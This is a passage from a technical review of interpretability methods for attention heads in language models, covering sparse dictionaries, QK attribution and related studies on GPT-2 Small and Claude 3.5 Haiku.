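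They also replaced several layers at once, grouped by the types of head in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The reconstructions worked for the layers with previous-token heads (2 and 4) and induction heads (5 and 6), but not for layer 0 or the layers with S-inhibition heads (7 and 8) or name-mover heads (9 to 11). The researchers could therefore study the positional signal where the induction heads write it, but could not follow it through dictionary latents to the prediction, so they obtained no end-to-end circuit.

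General quality scores would not have predicted these failures. The layer 0 dictionary failed on this task, even though it recovered more of the loss on ordinary text than any other. The layer 1 dictionary passed despite recovering less than most. A dictionary can reconstruct nearly everything that matters on average and still lose the small part that a particular task needs. In their post, the researchers call the dictionaries "far from a silver bullet" and recommend starting any circuit analysis with a check like this one.

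They guess that the middle layers need general latents, such as one for a repeated token, while the late layers need a separate latent for each name, such as "the name Mary is next". There would be many of these latents, each firing rarely. In 100,000 tokens, a latent for a name that appears once gets one training example, while a latent that fires on 1% of tokens gets 1,000. The guess does not obviously explain layer 0, unless the duplicate-token heads there also write information specific to each name.

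### A comparison with supervised dictionaries

Low scores on a task are hard to interpret without knowing how well any dictionary could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a standard of comparison for the same task. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that is the right answer (IO, for indirect object), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated each activation as

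a ≈ average + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos

The vector for IO = "Mary", for example, is the average activation over prompts where "Mary" is the right answer, minus the average over all prompts. This dictionary is supervised because the researchers supplied the concepts, whereas an autoencoder must learn them without labels.

They trained the autoencoders on the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, not on concatenated head outputs. The results are therefore relevant to attention dictionaries in general but are not direct measurements of Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries. One set of autoencoders learned only from prompts for this task, and another from ordinary web text.

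Two of the tests concern the reconstruction â as a whole. For sufficiency, the researchers replaced the activation with â and checked whether the model could still do the task. For necessity, they removed what the dictionary had captured and kept only the average and the error:

a → average + (a − â)

If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, performance should fall as much as when the average alone replaces the activation. Autoencoders trained on the task did well on both tests, but those trained on web text did not. Makelov and colleagues think this is because the task prompts better match what the tests measure. This fits the guess about rare names, since names are common in the task prompts, but those prompts also differ from web text in many other ways.

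A third test is whether latents can control the model's behavior. To change the right answer from "Mary" to "Kate", for instance, the researchers removed one latent from the activation and added another. They checked whether the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the real activation from a prompt with "Kate". With the supervised dictionary, the equivalent edit swaps one u_IO vector for another.

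Success in this test means little if the swap replaces nearly everything in the activation. A dictionary with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of the three attributes. Swapping one latent would then always give the right result, but it would change all three attributes at once, so the dictionary would not have separated them. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measured the share of the reconstruction that each edit removed. For a latent with activation f_i and decoder vector d_i, the share is

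f_i d_i · (â − b) / ||â − b||²

where b is the decoder bias. The shares of all the active latents add up to 1.

Standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task. Two newer kinds, gated and TopK, came close to the dictionary, especially when the researchers chose the best latents for each edit without regard to their meaning. Performance fell sharply when the researchers froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values, so the trained directions matter. The method also worked on a task where the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping two latents in the outputs of seven heads gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an intervention.

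These successes come from autoencoders trained on a few sentence templates. For the Mary-and-John task, the autoencoders trained on web text were even worse at editing, but they all used the older L1 design, so the comparison doesn't show how well a TopK autoencoder trained on ordinary text would do. In a test on a small model trained on children's stories, changing up to eight latents of TopK autoencoders trained on general text did not produce the full effect of a supervised edit. But that test used the residual stream, not an attention layer.

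The supervised dictionary also confirms that the order of the names matters, but it can't test the role of "and". All the templates join the two names with "and", so the name that comes first is always the one before "and".

### Signals that single latents miss

Makelov and colleagues found two ways in which an autoencoder can hide a signal that the model uses. The first is splitting the signal across many latents. Pos has only two values, but in the queries of name-mover head 10.0, their autoencoders typically represented it with ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that shared a value of Pos but had no other clear meaning as a group. They also built a toy model in which splitting a two-valued signal gave a lower training loss than using one latent per value, regardless of the amount of data. So neither more data nor better optimization would necessarily remove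 the problem.

When a signal is split across several latents, removing them one at a time can miss it. Suppose a signal adds 1.5 to the logit difference, and ten latents carry it, each on a different tenth of the prompts. Removing any one of them lowers the average by only 0.15, so none would pass the 0.2 threshold that Kissane and colleagues used. Redundant latents cause a similar problem, because the others still carry the signal after one is removed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to steer latents in both directions instead of ablating them.

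The "and" study itself contains a hint of this. When Kissane and colleagues later examined what determines where name-mover head 9.9 attends, they found 44256 and a fourth layer 5 latent, 3047, which the ablations had not singled out.

The second problem is that autoencoders can miss a signal the model uses when another signal is larger. The queries of head 10.0 contain both the right name and the repeated name, and the model uses them about equally, since removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the best autoencoders had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the right names but only 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the right names are slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the autoencoders learned more latents for the repeated names.

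### Identifying heads instead of latents

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used an autoencoder on the same task, but to find the heads in the circuit. They averaged each head's output over all positions in a prompt and trained one autoencoder, shared by all 144 heads, on the results. It had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 numbers in each input, and was trained on ten prompts. Half were normal prompts for the task. In the other half, a third name replaced the repeated one, so there was no right answer.

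The method labels each head on each prompt with the index of its most active latent. It then scores each head by the fraction of its distinct labels that occur only on the normal prompts. If a head gets labels 3, 7 and 9 on the normal prompts and 3 and 5 on the altered ones, two of its four distinct labels occur only on the normal prompts, so it scores 0.5. Heads with high scores become part of the proposed circuit. The whole process takes less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small, whereas methods that ablate components one by one can take hours.

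O'Neill and Bui tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with activations from prompts in which the names were swapped.

| Heads left intact | Number of heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 |
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads outside O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | −2.23 |
| None | 0 | −3.55 |

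The 40 heads are enough to do the task. They include the two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10. An earlier automated method found these two only when its threshold was so low that it also included many irrelevant heads. However, O'Neill and Bui chose the cutoff for their circuit by how well the circuit matched the known one, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a task that nobody has studied.

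O'Neill and Bui's experiments also provide little evidence about whether latents are causal, because they intervened on heads and never on a latent. A label that appears only on normal prompts shows that a head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt, but later layers may not use that difference. In the task about years, for example, the method selected several heads in layers 10 and 11, although earlier work had attributed that part of the computation to MLP layers. O'Neill and Bui could not say whether those heads do anything useful for the task.

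## Why a head attends where it does: what these latents leave out

A dictionary trained on concatenated head outputs describes what the heads output, but not why they attended where they did. Queries and keys affect a head's output only through the attention weights. The autoencoder never receives the scores behind those weights, and DFA treats the weights as fixed. If two models have different query and key weights but the same attention patterns and value vectors on every training text, their head outputs are identical, so the same training run gives both models the same dictionary, head attributions and DFA.

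Some of these differences are harmless because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax's output. Scores of 5, 2 and 0, for example, give the same weights as 8, 5 and 3. Other differences matter. Suppose one head attends to the most recent number and another to the most recent token that follows a dollar sign. If every number in the training text follows a dollar sign, the two heads have the same patterns on that text. But at the end of "$40 for 3 days", the first attends to "3" and the second to "40".

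Two different rules for where a head attends are unlikely to produce exactly the same outputs across varied training text. But even when their outputs differ, the dictionary contains only the outputs, so a researcher still has to infer the rule.

### What source and destination tokens suggest

Latents offer clues to why a head attends where it does. When a latent fires, DFA by source position shows which earlier tokens contributed, and one can compare them with the token at which it fires. The "board" latent fires on a token that also appeared just before an earlier "board", and it draws on that "board", which suggests that the head matches prefixes. How the head finds the match depends on the query-key (QK) computation, which Kissane and colleagues list among the parts of the model their work does not explain.

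A latent's source tokens can mislead when a head attends to a token for one reason and copies something else from it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* gives the example of a latent that fires when the previous token is an adjective. The head attends to the previous token whatever its part of speech, but someone who looked only at the latent's source tokens might conclude that the head selects for adjectives.

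DFA also shows only the tokens that contributed. A token that received no attention contributes nothing, whether its score was slightly or far below the highest score.

### One attention score as a sum of latent pairs

One layer's latents can help explain where a later head attends, because that layer's output becomes part of the later head's queries and keys. Kissane and colleagues tried this on name-mover head 9.9 in the Mary-and-John task. They followed one path, in which S-inhibition head 8.6 copies the layer 5 attention output from the second "John" to the last word of the prompt, where it becomes part of head 9.9's query.

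Let d_i be the decoder vector of a layer 5 attention latent with activation f_i. On the key side, let u_r be the decoder vector of a residual-stream latent with activation g_r at the name after "and". Each pair of latents contributes

f_i g_r (W_OV W_O d_i)^T W_Q^T W_K u_r

to the attention score. Here W_O is the output projection of layer 5, W_OV is the product of head 8.6's output and value matrices, and W_Q and W_K belong to head 9.9. (The formula leaves out normalization and head 8.6's attention weight.)

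The calculation needs a second dictionary because head 9.9 computes its keys from the whole residual stream, which is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of earlier MLPs and attention layers. Latents from one attention layer describe only a small part of that sum. The researchers used residual-stream autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had already trained.

| Sentence order | Attention latents on the query side | Name after "and" | Effect on its score |
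|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … John" | 7515 and 27535 | "Mary", the right answer | Raised |
| "Mary and John … John" | 44256 and 3047 | "John", the wrong answer | Lowered |

In both orders, the main key-side latents are 16927 and 4444, which seem to fire on names that follow "and". They form eight pairs with the four query-side latents, which carry the "and" signal. These pairs explain 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, while all the terms that include an error from either dictionary explain about 15%.

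The table also corrects the earlier account of head 8.6 by Wang and colleagues, who described S-inhibition heads as steering attention away from the repeated name. On this path, head 8.6 does that in one sentence order but steers attention toward the right name in the other.

The percentages cover only one path into one attention score. Head 9.9's query also contains what the other S-inhibition heads write, and where it attends depends on how the second name's score compares with the first's, a comparison the analysis did not include. The calculation also assumes that head 8.6 attends to the second "John" and does not explain why. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) likewise used autoencoder latents to explain particular attention scores.

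### Autoencoders on queries and keys

A more direct approach is to train dictionaries on the query and key vectors. Farrell did this for single heads in GPT-2 Small and in a two-layer attention-only model, in a two-week project written up as *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*.

In the small model's previous-token head, nearly every latent corresponds to one position in the text. The query latent for position 40 has a large dot product with the key latent for position 39, and so on down the sequence, which is how the head attends to the previous token. A few latents depend on the token instead. One key latent fires on fragments such as "scr" and "gr", which usually come before a vowel, and the query latent that best matches it fires on endings such as "ist" and "ed".

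In the induction head, query latents typically represent "the current token is X" and key latents represent "the previous token was X". Farrell tested one of these latents on the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", where the model should continue with "urs", the next piece of the name.

| Key latents kept in the reconstruction | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| Original model, no reconstruction | 0.89 |
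| All | 0.88 |
| All except "the previous token was D" | 0.008 |
| Only "the previous token was D" | 0.78 |

Farrell then subtracted the same latent from the keys in a repeating sequence of random tokens. Induction became much worse for "D" than for the other tokens. This is causal evidence about what the head matches on, which a dictionary of head outputs can't provide.

The method worked less well in GPT-2 Small. Using reconstructed vectors reduced head 5.1's attention to "urs" from 0.63 to 0.13. Often about 85% of the latents were dead, and avoiding this took around 500 active latents per input. Even the query dictionary for head 5.1 had 91 active at a time, more than the 64 numbers in the vector it was reconstructing. A high count is not always a serious problem, since a single latent accounted for most of the effect in the Dursley example.

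Farrell also looked briefly at name-mover head 9.9. The largest dot product between the query at the last word and the key at "Mary" linked a latent for "names have appeared" with one for "this is a first name". But the same pair also had the largest dot product for both "John" tokens, so it doesn't explain why the head prefers "Mary". The calculation left out how strongly each latent fired.

### Training on the attention pattern

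Autoencoders on queries and keys are trained to reconstruct all the variation in those vectors, much of which has little or no effect on attention. If three tokens have scores of 6, 0 and −4, the first gets 99.7% of the attention. A large change to the third token's key could lower its score to −14, but the attention weights would stay almost the same. Separate dictionaries also don't show which query latents interact with which key latents.

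Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, addressed both problems in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two transcoders, networks that resemble autoencoders but predict a different vector from the one they receive. Both take the residual stream as input, and one predicts the queries of all 12 heads while the other predicts the keys. They were trained mainly to match the model's attention patterns, with reconstruction of the queries and keys as an auxiliary goal.

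Next, they listed how much each pair of latents adds to each head's score, which gave about 69 million numbers for 2,400 latents on each side and 12 heads. They then trained a mask to set as many of these as possible to zero while still reconstructing the attention patterns well. Between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, less than 0.1%, and the model performed almost as well with the reconstructed patterns as with its own. The baseline was lenient, though, because removing these patterns does little harm compared with removing other parts of the model.

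The reduction is also less impressive than it seems, because most of the 69 million numbers involve latents that never fired and so could not have mattered. Between 80% and 95% of the latents in both dictionaries were dead, leaving at most 480 live ones on each side. Across the 12 heads, these can form at most about 2.8 million combinations, and the mask kept at least 0.9% of those.

Some pairs of query and key latents are informative. In layer 10, a name-mover head (10.0) and the copy-suppression head (10.7) have the same strongest pair, in which a query latent that fires mostly on prepositions and conjunctions attends to a key latent for names. Another query latent, which fires on titles that precede a name, attends to the same key latent. Head 10.0 responds to these two query latents with different strengths. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that models may have several name-mover heads because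 there are several reasons to look for a name.

Other pairs seemed hard to interpret, and interpreting a pair from its top examples is even more error-prone than interpreting one latent. The table of pairs also grows with the square of the dictionary size, so with 16,384 latents on each side, it would have about 3.2 billion entries for one GPT-2 layer. Wynroe reported that ordinary autoencoders on the queries and keys needed about 16,000 latents to match the attention patterns comparably well, which supports the idea that much of the variation in those vectors doesn't affect attention.

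### Anthropic's attempts to replace the computation

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to produce the same outputs as the original layer from the same inputs. Unlike an autoencoder trained on head outputs, this replacement layer has to learn its own rules for where to attend.

They wanted each new head to do one job, so they penalized complexity with

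(‖W_QK‖_* × ‖W_OV‖_*)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A matrix that uses more independent directions tends to have a larger nuclear norm. Suppose every nonzero singular value is 1 and β is 0.75. The table compares the total penalty for keeping a computation in one head with the penalty for splitting it into heads that each use a single direction for matching and a single direction for copying.

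| Computation | One head | Split heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated patterns, each with its own match and output | 31.6 | 10 |
| Ten matching directions, each needed with all ten copied directions | 31.6 | 100 |

The penalty favors splitting the unrelated patterns, which takes only ten small heads, but keeping the second computation whole, because splitting it would take a hundred. The second computation resembles induction, where a head uses the same rule to find a token regardless of what it then copies.

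Some of the new heads performed induction or followed recognizable three-token patterns, but the results were messy, and the team could not solve the training problems. He and colleagues later developed a broadly similar method, low-rank sparse attention.

Jermyn and colleagues then studied the attention patterns alone, with a method they call QK diagonalization. They encode a head's queries and keys into two lists of latents and let each query latent interact only with the key latent that has the same number. The sum of these interactions, passed through a softmax, has to match the original pattern. A researcher can read each pair separately, without the huge table that Wynroe and Sharkey had to prune. The drawback is that some latents have to be duplicated. If prepositions and titles both lead a head to attend to names, for example, the dictionary needs two copies of the latent for names.

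With one direction per latent, the team struggled to bring the normalized error below about 0.25 while keeping far fewer latents active than a head has dimensions. Around a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more latents did not improve it. These latents often went beyond plain token matching. One matched surnames, and another matched syllables in words that start with C or K. The team suspected that many attention rules need several directions at once, and moved on to latents with more than one direction.

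Luger and colleagues later gave a similar reason to expect the problem to be hard. In GPT-2 Small, a head's score compares two positions along up to 64 directions, and they doubt that a sum of one-direction heads can approximate every real head. Some rules may need only two to six directions, and researchers have interpreted that many before, but other rules may need nearly all 64.

### QK attribution

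Kamath and colleagues took a different approach: they kept the model's own attention layers and explained scores one at a time. Their method, QK attribution, is a general version of the name-mover calculation. With dictionaries trained on the residual stream, write the vectors at the current position t and the source position s as

x_t = Σ_i f_i u_i + b + ε_t

x_s = Σ_j g_j u_j + b + ε_s

Multiplying out the score gives

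x_t^T W_QK x_s = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (u_i^T W_QK u_j) + terms with a bias or an error

If 50 latents are active at each position, there are 2,500 pairs. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest. The sum is exact because it includes the errors, but it is useful only if the errors are small.

In one prompt used to test the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the narrator mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later begins another sentence about "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copy "Sally" respond both to the token being a name and to its being the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" latent from these heads' keys at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead. Nothing else at that position was changed, so the result is good evidence about why the heads attended there.

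The intervention had to cover 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, it needed to cover fewer than half as many, so later heads had probably been compensating for the intervention.

One attention score can have several causes. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" partly because a "Mary" latent matches one for "the token after Mary", and partly because both positions have a latent for an aunt's or uncle's name. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. The head must therefore compare the two positions along at least two directions, because with only one, latents that score well with their own partners would also score well with each other's, up to sign.

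A revealing case for dictionaries of head outputs is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Researchers found that some heads attend from the color word to "banana" when the color fits, and others do so when it doesn't. The first group writes something like "plausible property" and the second something like "discordant statement". Both groups read fairly generic information about nouns from "banana", along with some banana latents. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with "yellow".

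DFA would trace both outputs to "banana", whichever answer is right. Whether the color fits can be read from which heads attend, but not from the values they copy. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

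QK attribution explains scores, but a score alone doesn't determine a weight. If a token has a score of 4 and its only rival has a score of 1, the token gets 95% of the attention. If the rival has a score of 6, the token gets 12%. What the scores do determine is the ratio between two weights:

log(A_ts / A_tr) = score_ts − score_tr

Decomposing the difference between two source positions' attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents shows exactly why the head prefers one position to the other. Terms that are the same for both positions cancel. If normalization is ignored, these include every product of a query latent with the constant key-side bias. Such a term can therefore rank high among the terms for one position without affecting the attention pattern.

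Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. Error terms also leave some explanations incomplete. For example, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" latent, but they could not trace how the model had computed that latent.

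### From examples to rules

QK attribution applies to one prompt at a time, whereas *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* looks for rules that hold across prompts. The researchers combined their single-head dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with existing residual-stream dictionaries for the inputs. For an output latent, they looked for a key latent k that raises its activation when copied and a query latent q that attends to k. Each pair gives the rule that the output latent fires if k appears earlier and q is present now. In the first layer, one latent follows the rule "If … then".

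About 100 pairs per latent, out of a maximum of 10,000, were enough to describe most latents well. However, the test was easy because it covered only whether a latent was on or off, and it compared the latent's 100 strongest examples with 100 random ones where it was off. In later layers, the rules were less accurate and needed more pairs.

Rules that depend on a word being absent are hard to discover from examples. One latent fires at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but an earlier "twitter" suppresses it. Suppose the head gives "://" a score of 3, "twitter" a score of 4 and the start of the text a score of 0. Copying "://" adds 1 to the latent, copying "twitter" subtracts 0.5, and the start adds nothing.

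| Earlier tokens | Attention to "://" | Attention to "twitter" | Latent's pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "://" only | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
| "://" and "twitter" | 0.27 | 0.72 | −0.10 |

The word "twitter" draws attention away and also lowers the latent's activation. The latent then doesn't fire, so "twitter" never appears among its activating examples, and DFA on those examples can't reveal the rule.

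The researchers confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding distracting words to the start of real texts. The more copies they added, the lower the latents' average activation fell. It is unclear how common these rules are, since the paper variously reports that over a quarter, over a third, or a majority of the latents have distractors. The researchers also found a few latents that depend on how often a word appears, such as one that fires more strongly after several uses of "games".

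The search assumes that the latent that attracts attention is also the one whose content the head copies, so it would miss the adjective example, where position attracts the attention. It also treats each pair separately, but a head might attend from "then" to "If" only when the two are close together.

### Reading the pairs from the weights

One can also look for the pairs without training a dictionary. Singular value decomposition writes a head's QK matrix as a sum of simple parts, so that

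x_t^T W_QK x_s = Σ_k σ_k (p_k · x_t)(q_k · x_s)

Each part multiplies the current position's component along one direction, p_k, by the source position's component along another, q_k, and σ_k weights the product. A GPT-2 head has at most 64 parts. Researchers had noticed in several studies that these directions often match meaningful features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when this should happen.

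A toy model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has one attention head. The head had to attend whenever feature 0 was present at the current position and feature 1 at the source. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two directions associated with it matched the two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 feature pairs, and the directions matched the features in every pair.

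For a single pair, they proved that the learned directions are proportional to

C_X⁻¹ x and C_Y⁻¹ y

where x and y are the two features, and C_X and C_Y measure how all the features at each position overlap. If the features spread evenly in all directions, these matrices only rescale, and the match is exact. Otherwise the head's directions tilt away from x and y to avoid responding to other features.

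When a head matches many pairs of features, the singular vectors can recover them only if the features are nearly at right angles to each other, because singular vectors always are. The features in the toy model became so during training. The pairs must also differ in strength. If two are equally strong, the decomposition can mix them in infinitely many ways, and the matrix gives no way to pick out the meaningful one. The toy head's target strengths were all different, ranging from 26 down to 7. A real induction head that treats thousands of tokens much alike would be a harder test, since it has far more matches to represent than dimensions.

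Researchers can't observe the true features in a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that a few parts should account for most of a score. They report evidence for this in GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence supports the theory only indirectly, because a sum can have few large terms even if those terms mean nothing to a person.

A method that allows larger groups of directions may suit real heads better. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into small subspaces. A head's scores are high when the query and key contain matching features in one of these subspaces. The researchers tested the method in a simplified setting, then used it to find interpretable subspaces in large language models.

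Rotary position embeddings complicate all of these methods because they make the matrix between two positions depend on the distance between them. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix at the core of the calculation when a model has rotary embeddings or bias terms.

### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

HeadVis, Luger and colleagues' tool for inspecting attention heads, combines QK attribution with examples from ordinary text. It shows how much of a head's behavior can lie in where it attends. In a poem, one induction head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" doesn't appear earlier in the poem, so this can't be ordinary induction. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair of latents is a query latent for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key latent for a line break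 after an "ee" sound.

The head's output is the same as in ordinary induction, since the head reads a line break and predicts another. A latent in a dictionary of head outputs could therefore mean "a line break is next by induction" whether the head had matched a sound or a token. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Induction scores miss these "fuzzy" matches because they count only repeated tokens. The fuzzier heads tend to be in later layers than the literal ones.

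Attribution was less successful with the line-width head, which also joins the two tokens of a split year. On individual examples, the strongest pair links a key latent for the token "1" with a query latent for the three digits that follow. This suggests the head should treat all years from 1000 to 1999 alike, yet it attends strongly only up to 1986. The attributions explain why the head attends in the examples examined, but they don't predict the cutoff, which remains unexplained. A natural next step would be to split the attention scores for 1986 and 1987 into latent pairs and compare them.

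Controlled prompts revealed a rule in the third head that was not apparent from ordinary examples. This head picks out the foreign city from a list. To see how it does this, Luger and colleagues computed its query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, then subtracted each set's average from the vectors in that set.

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
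| Country query and keys of other cities | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

The head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity, so a country's own cities get low scores and the head attends most to the foreign city. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. DFA would show that the head copied from the foreign city, but not that it had suppressed the others.

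In one example from ordinary text that seemed not to fit, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The pair of latents with the largest attribution was an Ivory Coast latent and a Zambia latent at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written the Zambia latent at "a".

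When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as expected from suppression. The median weight for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below the original 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of that original weight.

A dictionary of head outputs could partly explain this example. If the dictionary for the earlier head's layer had a latent for Zambia, that latent would fire at "a", and DFA would trace it to the nonprofit's name. Explaining why the later head responded to that latent would still require the later head's query and key weights.
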